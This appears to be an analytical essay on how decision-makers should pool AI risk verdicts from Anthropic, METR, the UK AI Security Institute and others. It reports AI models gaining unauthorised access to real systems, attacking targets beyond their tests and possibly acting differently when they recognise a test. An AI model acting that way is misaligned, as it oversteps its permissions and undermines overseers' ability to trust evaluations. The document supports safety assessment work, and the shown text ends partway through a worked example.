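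A record of past reports limits how high the risk can be when two calibrated assessors agree, even if nobody knows why they agree. The more often they agree on a figure, the less the risk can exceed it. Suppose each assessor gives a probability of 3% to 100 out of 1,000 models. About three of each assessor's 100 models will cause harm. If both gave 3% to the same 50 models, at most about three of those 50 are harmful, so the probability of harm when both report 3% is at most about 6%. If both gave 3% to only ten of the same models, it could be as high as 30%.

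## Turning verdicts on AI models into comparable probabilities

Every pooling rule needs the assessors' probabilities for the same event, and published verdicts on AI models rarely supply them. An assessor may give a verbal grade such as "low risk", decide that a model has not crossed a threshold, or publish a test score. Two verdicts may also concern different harms, periods, model versions or safeguards.

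### What "very low" and "low" mean

Two reports by the same developer show how hard verbal grades are to compare. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 graded the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible", and its *Risk Report* of August 2026 graded it as "low". Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Several had come to light in about the two weeks before the August report. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In another, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

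According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a verdict of "very low", but chose "low" as a precaution because it had become less certain. Less certainty in a safety argument can considerably raise the estimated probability of harm. Suppose the probability is 0.1% if the argument is sound and 5% if it isn't. With a 2% chance that the argument is unsound, the overall probability is about 0.2%. With a 10% chance, it is about 0.6%, three times as high.

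Nobody outside the company can tell whether the change of grade means a threefold increase, a tenfold increase or something else. Mowshowitz points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. After reading the same report, he leans towards "medium".

Anthropic's other documents suggest that each grade covers a wide range. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from the company's models of summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic later graded Claude Mythos Preview "very low" too, but said the risk was higher than before. The February report graded three of its four categories of risk as some form of "very low", but all four together as "low". In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of a document on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two configurations of one model, from "low" alignment risk to "very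 low". On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described Fable 5's risk as very low. Three weeks later, a report that covered Mythos 5 gave the grade of "low".

The February and August grades also answer different questions.

| | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grade | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Name of the threat | Sabotage | Misalignment in high-stakes settings |
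| Main models | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" |
| Honest mistakes by a model | Included | Excluded |

Leaving out honest mistakes should lower the probability, while more capable models may raise it, so the difference between the two grades is not the change in any single probability. The event is also hard to define. In February, Anthropic gave priority to cases where sabotage would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least half, but nobody could check afterwards whether the likelihood had risen that much.

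A verdict can also rest on safeguards that turn out not to be working. In its February report, Anthropic graded the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and listed filters that block dangerous answers among the protections. The Next Web later reported, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, that the filters had not been running on some of the company's traffic since May 2025. In August, Anthropic retroactively raised the February grade to "low". If it had given one probability with the filters working and another without them, readers could have corrected the estimate themselves.

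Other kinds of verdict are no easier to convert. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that this risk was very low. The risk could still be very low, so this finding alone doesn't give a probability. Test scores have a similar problem. Mowshowitz describes a test of whether models can diagnose past technical problems at Anthropic. Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could replace its research staff. The gap between the two scores doesn't show how likely any harm is.

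### What a verdict has to contain

To be ready for pooling, a verdict needs six things:

- **One event**, defined so that someone could later check whether it happened.
- **One period**, such as the twelve months after release.
- **The conditions**, including the model version, who can use it and which safeguards are working.
- **The prior**, as it stood before the assessor examined the model.
- **A probability or a range**, with a statement of how confident the assessor is that the range is right.
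- **The evidence used**, in enough detail to show what other assessors also had.

For example, an institute might report a 2% probability that a named model, released to the public with its filters on, will enable a cyberattack causing over $1 billion in damage within a year. It would add that it started from 1% and used both the developer's test logs and its own tests.

A decision-maker can sometimes convert verdicts that cover different periods or assume different conditions. A constant risk of 3% a year, for example, is a risk of 8.7% over three years. If a developer puts the probability of a harm at 0.2% with safeguards working, and an institute puts it at 10% with safeguards off, the two may not disagree. If the safeguards have a 5% chance of failing, the overall probability is 95% × 0.2% + 5% × 10%, or about 0.7%. Pooling the two figures without this conversion would give 5.1% with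 the linear pool and 1.5% with the logarithmic pool.

### Structured elicitation

Structured elicitation helps make experts' probabilities comparable by fixing the question before anyone answers it. The best-known form is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts give separate estimates with reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round study typically takes three to four months.

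Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, apply a variant of this method to AI-assisted cyberattacks. They divide an attack scenario into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that each step succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. They first estimate these quantities without AI, which gives every expert the same baseline. Then they ask how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular test task more than nine times in ten, but no harder task that reliably. For instance, how likely would a criminal group with that model be to develop a certain kind of malware? Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty lets them convert test scores into probabilities.

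The experts answer using the IDEA protocol, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It has four steps:

1. The experts make their own estimates.
2. They discuss these estimates as a group.
3. They revise their estimates in light of the discussion.
4. The organisers combine the revised estimates.

For each quantity, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two values. Asking for all four is meant to reduce overconfidence. A single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

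To combine the estimates, Murray and colleagues use a simulation that picks one expert at random for each run and uses that expert's figures for every step. On average, this amounts to a linear pool of the experts' complete models. The method keeps each expert's assumptions together, which makes sense if the experts hold rival models.

Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. In one check, the researchers altered three of twelve probabilities and their supporting reasons before sending them to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. The check involved only one reviewer, but a similar test is hard to imagine for words like "significantly". Murray and colleagues argue that such words make predictions much harder to falsify. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, people know to look for an error.

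The method probably understates the total risk when rare, extreme outcomes account for much of the harm, and its creators recommend modelling those outcomes separately. It also leaves out some connections between the quantities. For example, more people will probably attempt an attack if it is more likely to succeed.

### How discussion increases overlap

The second step of the IDEA protocol changes how the decision-maker should pool the results, because conversation turns private evidence into shared evidence.

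Suppose three experts start from a prior of 1%, and each has independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Before they discuss it, each reports 2.9%. If they then explain their evidence fully and everyone accepts it, each should report 21.4%.

| | Each report | Logarithmic pool | Multiplicative pool | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 2.9% | 2.9% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
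| After full discussion | 21.4% | 21.4% | 99.5% | 21.4% |

The multiplicative pool is right before the discussion but badly wrong afterwards, which is the only time an average is right. Extremizing the second-round estimates away from the old prior would make the same mistake as multiplying them.

Real discussions are less complete than this, and experts may move towards the middle of the group without learning why the others disagree. Suppose three experts start at 1%, only one has further evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 9, and all three settle on the average of their log-odds. They then agree on 2.1%, although the evidence supports 8.3%. Agreement after a discussion can therefore mean the experts have shared their evidence or that they have ignored some of it.

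A decision-maker should therefore keep the first-round estimates and the reasons for them. Discussion is still useful because it can expose misread questions and faulty reasoning.

### Whether a simulated panel is several assessors

Because expert panels are slow and expensive, researchers have tried to simulate them with language models. Lorenz and Fritz give one model five different personas, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence specialist. Each persona makes an estimate, the same model writes an anonymous summary, and the personas revise their answers. Lorenz and Fritz can't directly observe the quantities they want to estimate, such as the chance that a certain kind of attack succeeds, so they test the method on related questions with known answers.

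In the first test, the panel predicted how often an AI agent would succeed on a set of cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents. For panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, predicted and actual success rates correlated at 0.91 to 0.98 on three benchmarks. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points when predicting the mean of the other agents. The personas were less good at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

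The second test checked whether the estimates depended on relevant evidence. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation fell to −0.22 on one benchmark and −0.40 on another, compared with 0.97 and 0.92 when the names were restored. Most of the gain came from revealing which agent was involved, so the panels relied heavily on the underlying model's existing information about the agents or its inferences about them.

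Lorenz and Fritz also compared simulated panels with human ones. In an earlier study, two human panels had estimated how likely attackers were to succeed in developing malware with AI's help. The panel simulated with GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by 5 percentage points on average, and the panel simulated with Opus 4.1 differed from the same one by 12.8. The two human panels differed from each other by 16.6.

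These results suggest that a simulated panel can be a useful assessor, but not that it should count as five separate assessors. In a test on ransomware questions, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the personas had seen a summary of each other's views, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models shrank only to 4.4. Replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the panel's estimates of malware risk by only 2 to 3 points.

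Suppose the personas typically differ by 2.4 points, and their average is off by about 5 points, as in the benchmark tests. If the errors are normally distributed, their correlation is about 0.9, and the five personas provide about as much information as 1.1 independent assessors. This rough calculation is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different questions. But it suggests that a decision-maker should average the personas to reduce noise, then count the result as one report.

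Using several language models helps, but they can make the same mistakes. One ransomware question gave both the share of victims who pay (30%) and the average payment among those who do ($550,000). The question was about the second figure, but four of the five personas on each model started by multiplying the two. When the researchers reworded the question, the panels' estimates moved much closer to the human ones. Although the two models came from different companies, both models' panels also put the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2050, under high warming, at about half the human experts' figure, which may itself have been wrong.

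Murray and colleagues report that their simulated experts were consistent, with estimates based on two similar benchmarks differing by at most 3.6 percentage points. This suggests that random error is small, but a model with a steady bias would give similar estimates too.

### Discounting an interested assessor

A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to call it safe. The decision-maker can allow for this with the supra-Bayesian method, by estimating how likely the developer would be to call the model safe if it were safe, and how likely if it were dangerous.

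Suppose a developer would report "low risk" 95% of the time when the risk is low, and 70% of the time when the model is dangerous. The likelihood ratio for danger given a "low risk" verdict is 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. If the decision-maker's prior probability of danger is 1%, that verdict lowers it only to 0.74%. The table compares this with an assessor who has no stake in the result and would miss only 10% of dangerous models.

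| Assessor and verdict | Chance if the risk is low | Chance if the model is dangerous | Likelihood ratio for danger | Moves 1% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interested, "low risk" | 95% | 70% | 0.74 | 0.74% |
| Interested, "not low" | 5% | 30% | 6 | 5.7% |
| Disinterested, "low risk" | 95% | 10% | 0.11 | 0.11% |
| Disinterested, "not low" | 5% | 90% | 18 | 15.4% |

The percentages are guesses, since no developer has a long record of verdicts on models that proved dangerous, but changing them doesn't much affect the conclusion about reassurance. If the developer would call 50% of dangerous models low-risk, a low-risk verdict lowers a 1% probability of danger to 0.53%. If it would call 90% of them low-risk, the probability falls only to 0.95%.

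Bad news from an assessor with a stake in a favorable verdict is much more informative than good news. In the table, "not low" multiplies the odds of danger by 6, while "low risk" reduces them by only about a quarter. Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" went against a developer's usual interest, so it deserves more weight than a change in the other direction would.

The discount applies to the developer's judgment, not necessarily to its evidence. If the developer publishes complete test logs, the decision-maker can assess them directly or ask someone else to. But if the developer chose which logs to publish, its interest still matters.

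Interest can also affect an outside review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. They add that Anthropic redacted nothing and that METR changed none of its conclusions during the process.

A developer's veto mainly affects how to interpret a missing review. Suppose a reviewer would write a favourable review of 90% of safe models and 40% of dangerous ones, and the developer blocks half of all unfavourable reviews. A favourable review has a likelihood ratio for danger of 0.40/0.90, or 0.44, with or without the veto. But if a reviewer started work and no review appeared, the ratio is 0.30/0.05, or 6. A decision-maker can use this only if they know that the developer commissioned a review. The calculation also assumes that the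 reviewer doesn't soften its conclusions to avoid a veto. If it does, even a published review is weaker evidence.

The August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Anthropic trained Claude, and Claude worked from Anthropic's account, so its review is not another independent verdict. Any criticism in it may still be worth following up. According to Mowshowitz, Claude raised the concern that the tests Anthropic uses to judge alignment might have shaped training.

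### Disagreement that survives shared information

Assessors can give very different probabilities even when they answer the same question and have no obvious stake in the result. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the long-term risk from AI for an adversarial collaboration. The median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the "concerned" group, made up of experts in the field, and 0.12% in the "skeptical" group, made up mainly of superforecasters.

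The participants discussed their reasons and worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between them by only about 1 point.

If the groups had disagreed mainly because each knew things the other didn't, the exchange should have brought them much closer. It seems more likely that they started from different priors or disagreed about how the world works and how to weigh the same arguments. Stubbornness may also have played a part.

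This kind of disagreement is no reason to extremize. Assessors who have exchanged arguments at length have little private evidence left, so the extremizing factor should be close to 1.

The groups also have no agreed anchor to extremize from, because the prior is part of their disagreement. The logarithmic pool of 20% and 0.12% is 1.7%. Doubling its log-odds distance from an anchor of 0.1% gives 23%, but doubling it from an anchor of 5% gives 0.6%. A decision-maker who chose the anchor would in effect be choosing one group's conclusion.

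A plain average may be the best available answer, but the result depends heavily on the type of average. The linear pool gives about 10%, six times as much as the logarithmic pool. The linear figure is better if the decision-maker treats the two worldviews as rival models.

The two human panels in the malware study had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Both saw the same task descriptions and started from the same 25% chance of success without AI, but their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, so they disagreed mainly about what the tasks implied. Extremizing from 25% would have treated two interpretations of the same descriptions as independent evidence.

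Some disagreements depend on the exact question. The groups in the 2023 exercise also estimated the chance that AI would have severe effects on humanity within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Because this question covered both a broader event and a much longer period, the answers don't show which change mattered more. But the groups' estimates were quite close here, after differing by more than a factor of a hundred on the narrower, shorter-term question, and a verbal grade such as "high risk" would have hidden that contrast.

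## What developers, government institutes and outside evaluators know in common

AI assessors don't usually publish an estimate of how closely their errors correlate, but they often describe the evidence they had. A decision-maker can use those descriptions to judge how much the assessors' verdicts overlap.

### How evidence reaches an assessor

Evidence about a model reaches assessors by several routes, which create different amounts of overlap.

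| Route | What assessors who use it have in common |
|---|---|
| The developer's internal data | Nothing, until the developer passes the data on |
| The developer's report | The facts the developer chose to include, and any mistakes in presenting them |
| Access to the same model | The model, including any tendency to behave differently in tests |
| Common benchmarks and tools | The questions, the scoring and any faults in the software |
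| Tests designed and run separately | The model, but not the questions or the scoring |

The developer starts with the most evidence, but it may not have used all of it. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests to find the three incidents of unauthorised access that it disclosed in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. The company found the set in August while gathering material to share with METR, an outside evaluator that had not yet reached any verdict. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

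A developer's report gives all its readers the same selection of facts and the same errors. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, it found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Any assessor who relied on the summary of the survey would have repeated the mistake.

Assessors with access to the model can run their own tests, but if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, everyone's results may be too reassuring. This was METR's main worry in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers Claude Opus 4.6. METR expected the model to be able to tell that many of Anthropic's test scenarios were artificial. Anthropic lists a similar concern among the limitations of its August 2026 report. More tests of the same kind wouldn't settle whether the results are too reassuring, even if a different assessor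 ran them.

Assessors may also share software. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes Inspect, a framework for running tests. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). A common framework makes results easier to compare, but a fault in how it runs or scores tests could affect all its users.

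A test supplier can also be a common source of error. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. If several assessors had used that partner's tests, one fault could have distorted all their results.

Assessors' evidence overlaps least when each designs and runs its own tests. The results are still somewhat correlated because they concern the same model, just as separate flips of one coin all depend on its bias.

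### The evidence behind METR's reviews

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times in 2026, with very different amounts of evidence.

| Subject of the review | What METR used |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (report received in March) | The unredacted report, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, outside research and METR's own tests |
| Automated research (May) | The February report, other non-public material, METR's own tests and later public evidence |
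| Misalignment (October) | Anthropic's internal version of the August report |
| Automated research (November) | A private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data |

The October review shares the most evidence with Anthropic's own verdict. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. When a reviewer who has only the developer's report agrees with its claim, the decision-maker learns nothing new about the model but gets some evidence that the developer's argument is sound.

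That evidence can still be valuable. In the earlier example, the probability of harm is 0.1% if the safety argument is sound and 5% if it isn't. With a 10% chance that the argument is unsound, the overall probability of harm is about 0.6%. Suppose a reviewer who sees only the report would notice 60% of serious flaws and never raise a false alarm. If the reviewer finds no flaw, the chance that the argument is unsound falls from 10% to 4.3%, and the probability of harm falls to about 0.3%.

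More reviewers of the same report could reduce the figure further, but never below 0.1%, because the report's evidence supports that level of risk even if its reasoning is perfect. Adding reviewers would stop helping sooner if they all tended to miss the same flaws.

METR's May review found problems in Anthropic's February report without new data. The report argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR objected that the staff survey was too small and that its questions were too coarse and poorly framed. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR published a second version of the review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make, but still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

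METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion. It said that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but that evidence since the model's release supported Anthropic's claim. METR's own evaluations suggested that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them.

METR's agreement adds more than a favourable review of the report would have, because METR reached the conclusion in a different way. But METR's criticisms mean that Anthropic's verdict deserves less weight than it first seemed to. For a decision-maker who accepts those criticisms, METR's verdict has reasonable support and Anthropic's has weak support, even though both put the risk at "very low".

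Anthropic gave its verdict in February, before some of the evidence that METR used in May was available. By May, everyone could see that there were no public reports of automation, so their absence counts as shared evidence. A decision-maker should use it to update both Anthropic's older verdict and the anchor before combining the two verdicts. Otherwise METR's verdict will seem to be based on more private evidence than it is.

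### What questions and answers reveal

In the sabotage review, METR used both its own evidence and Anthropic's. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", although it considered several of the supporting claims weak.

One of these claims was that Opus 4.6 resembled its predecessor closely enough for the earlier model's good behaviour to be reassuring. METR concluded that the differences could be too great for strong reassurance, based on its measurements of how long a task each model could complete, early results from evaluations it had not yet released, and what Anthropic had said privately about the model's training. METR's separate tests therefore weakened one of Anthropic's arguments, although the two organisations agreed on the overall risk.

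Anthropic's private answers led METR to drop one objection and treat another as minor. But they also revealed that an automated check of Anthropic's training environments had failed to run on 4% of them, and that an experiment on the model's ability to carry out hidden tasks had flaws in its method. Anthropic said the model had probably done worse in that experiment than the company had reported. This slightly reduced METR's concern about that ability, but made METR a little more suspicious of the report's other experiments.

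These exchanges, like any discussion between assessors, increased the overlap between the two verdicts. An evaluator could preserve some of the difference by recording a provisional verdict before asking the developer any questions.

METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Anthropic also knew about this record, so it was shared evidence. Neither organisation knew that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real system during a test in January, because Anthropic only found that incident in August. The incident doesn't contradict METR's statement, which was about public use, but it shows that two assessors can miss the same fact, and that their agreement doesn't protect against such an omission.

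### Better access and more overlap

Anthropic gave METR much greater access for the November review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then.

METR knew more about Anthropic's position than someone who had read only the report, but much of what it knew came from Anthropic, so its agreement is not a separate discovery that the risk was low. METR mainly contributed a second interpretation of the underlying data. It had a chance to notice if Anthropic's staff had misread the data or summarised them badly, but incomplete data would probably have misled both organisations.

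A decision-maker who could use only one of the two verdicts might reasonably choose METR's, since METR had seen much of Anthropic's evidence and had less reason to play down the risk. If they then add Anthropic's verdict, they shouldn't give it full weight, because the two verdicts share much of the same evidence.

The two conclusions in the November review are compatible. Models are supposed to cross an early-warning threshold before the danger becomes serious, so a model can be past the threshold while the risk of catastrophe is still low. A decision-maker who recorded only that METR "agreed" with Anthropic would miss the more worrying conclusion.

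People can also disagree about a threshold because they read the same evidence differently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". A developer meets it when AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told potential investors that it might "imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra works at METR, but had not worked on its investigation of Anthropic or seen the unredacted results. After reading METR's public account, Cotra concluded that Anthropic seemed to have already met the threshold.

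In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's estimate as roughly twice the rate of progress between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. The central estimate is close to the threshold and the range extends well to either side, so careful readers could easily reach different verdicts. Cotra's verdict is another opinion about much the same evidence, so a decision-maker shouldn't count it as further evidence of acceleration.

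### A government test of a developer's rating

AISI's cyber tests of two OpenAI models come closer to providing separate evidence. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI wanted to find out whether a model can discover and exploit a way into a network that has no intentionally planted route (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). It spent five months creating the network, which it built with the security firm SpecterOps (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

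| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI says these results support OpenAI's view that both of its Astra models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. AISI ran its own tests on its own network but relied on OpenAI's definition of "Critical". Its agreement is strong evidence about what the models can do, but it doesn't show that OpenAI set the threshold in the right place.

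AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show how often the public versions would help an attacker. A decision-maker estimating the probability of a successful attack would still need to know how well the safeguards work.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before the model's release, and OpenAI rated it "Critical" at launch soon afterwards. If OpenAI had AISI's results by then, its rating may already reflect them, in which case counting both verdicts in full would count the same runs twice. If OpenAI relied only on its own tests, the verdicts are based on separate evidence. The decision-maker needs to ask OpenAI which happened, because the verdicts could be the same either way.

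The 23 successful runs are also not independent evidence, because they all took place on the same network, which had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Repeated runs show that the models' success wasn't luck, but not how much it depended on this network or on the error. A decision-maker would learn more from a few runs on a second network, built by different designers, than from another dozen on Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure does suggest that the network wasn't easy for every capable model.

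In AISI's earlier study, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), researchers asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity test. They then watched for attacks on targets outside the test, such as supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software or services it relies on. Language models simulated every scenario, so no real system was at risk. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did.

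These findings complement the Zero Energy results, because an unauthorised attack on a well-defended company requires both the ability to carry it out and a tendency to try. For someone estimating that risk, a test of each is more useful than two tests of ability. However, a model may behave differently in the simulated scenarios if it recognises them as simulations. This is less of a problem for the Zero Energy results, because a model that breaks into a network has demonstrated the ability to do so.

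### The US institute

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI), a division of the Commerce Department. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) names the center as a partner in AISI's testing and research.

How much evidence the two institutes share depends on how they work together. If they run one set of tests jointly, they share the results, and two favourable verdicts should count as little more than one. If they run different tests on the same model in parallel, each has some private evidence. Outsiders can't currently tell which approach the institutes took in their latest work, because the US institute has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

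In September 2026, the White House asked for a US review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). It dropped this request in October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days and point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models.

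When two institutes review a model one after the other, their judgments can overlap in ways that parallel testing avoids. If the second institute knows the first one's verdict before it starts, it may look for the same problems and interpret unclear results the same way. It could prevent this by choosing its tests and recording its own verdict before reading the first institute's.

The episode also affects how to interpret a missing verdict. When a developer can veto a review, the absence of an expected review may be a bad sign about the model. But if AISI had published nothing about a model during those 17 days, the White House's request would have explained why, and the silence would have revealed little about how dangerous the model was.

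### Independent institutions and independent evidence

An assessor can be institutionally independent of the developer and still have no evidence of its own. METR was a separate organisation from Anthropic when it wrote the October review, but it saw only what Anthropic had written. A consultant whom the developer pays and can dismiss might run new tests and so have independent evidence, but would also have a reason to report it favourably.

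Pressure on an assessor and shared evidence affect different parts of the pooling calculation. Pressure changes how informative the assessor's verdict is. In the earlier example, the developer's "low risk" verdict provided little reassurance because the developer would give it to 70% of dangerous models. Shared evidence changes the correlation between verdicts. Removing a developer's veto doesn't reduce the overlap in evidence if the evaluator still reads only the developer's report, and an evaluator given new data still has the same reasons to please the developer.

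Shared pressure can also make assessors' errors more correlated. AISI relies on developers' goodwill for access, and outside evaluators may too. If they all soften their conclusions to keep that access, their verdicts will be wrong in the same direction even if each has run its own tests. Political pressure could have a similar effect on public bodies. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the US institute were asked to report informally to a White House office. This is relevant to how a decision-maker reads the institute's verdicts, though it doesn't show that anyone altered a test result.

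The terms of METR's work for Anthropic changed between the October and November reviews. The October review was subject to the veto described earlier. For the November review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing. Both reviews relied heavily on evidence from Anthropic.

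Redaction limits what readers can check but doesn't necessarily change what the evaluator concludes. In the sabotage review, METR judged five redactions and said that the hidden passages had little influence on its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions except where noted otherwise. For the investigation behind the November review, however, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

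### Publishing evidence as well as verdicts

If assessors published their evidence, decision-makers could identify the findings that appear in more than one assessment and count each of them only once. They could also update directly on a test result, without having to guess how much it had already influenced an assessor's verdict.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, so outside investigators should focus on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust its judgment on hard scientific questions.

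Cotra expects this to have several benefits. Companies could learn enough about each other's safety methods to try them, which matters because competitors find it hard to share such details privately. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from faster progress, could help set standards. Other people could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

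New evidence would also help with pooling. Evaluators who design an original test reduce the overlap between their verdict and the developer's, whereas verifying the developer's claims mostly tests the developer's reasoning. Checking is still worth doing, as the survey error shows, but having several organisations check the same report is a poor substitute for one new test.

Publishing private evidence would make it shared, as discussing it does, so a decision-maker should collect the assessors' probability judgments before publication. Later judgments would still be useful as interpretations of the published evidence, but not as new findings.

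The main objection is confidentiality. Anthropic said its redactions in METR's investigation were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A company has a commercial interest in keeping such information from its rivals. There may also be a safety reason: if faster AI research is itself dangerous, publishing the methods that speed it up could increase the danger the investigation was meant to measure.

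Security is another reason to withhold some evidence. A full account of a successful cyberattack could help attackers, and a detailed description of a company's monitoring could help someone evade it. Publishing test questions can also spoil a test, since later models may train on the answers. The sabotage report had five redactions, one for public safety and four for intellectual property. METR thought that disclosing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding, though it believed that Anthropic could have released some information in one of them with little harm.

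These objections justify withholding particular details, but not everything except the verdict. An evaluator can usually say what sort of evidence it saw, who produced that evidence and whether its conclusion depended on it. For its investigation of Anthropic, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. However, METR found that it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what they were meant to hide.

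Secrecy does the most harm when the hidden evidence is ambiguous. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Readers would have lost little by relying on METR's summary if the evidence had been clear, but other experts might have reached a different conclusion from this material, and nobody outside the two organisations can check whether they would.

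Evaluators also have limited time. Cotra gives the example of METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as the investigation's authors.

A government may not need the evidence to be published in full, because it could require developers to show the unredacted version to a few officials and several competing evaluators, under rules that protect secrets. The officials could then identify overlapping evidence and compare different readings of the same data. Outside scientists would benefit less, since they would still have to trust the evaluators' judgment.

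## A worked combination of three verdicts

Suppose a developer, a government institute and an outside evaluator have each assessed a new AI model, and an official must decide whether to delay its release. Every number in this example is invented. Each assessor reports the probability that the model, released to the public with its safeguards working, will enable a cyberattack causing over $1 billion in damage within a year. The assessors and the official all start from a prior of 1%.

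| | Probability | Odds | Odds relative to the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1% | 0.0101 | 1 |
| Developer | 2% | 0.0204 | 2.02 |
| Outside evaluator | 4% | 0.0417 | 4.13 |
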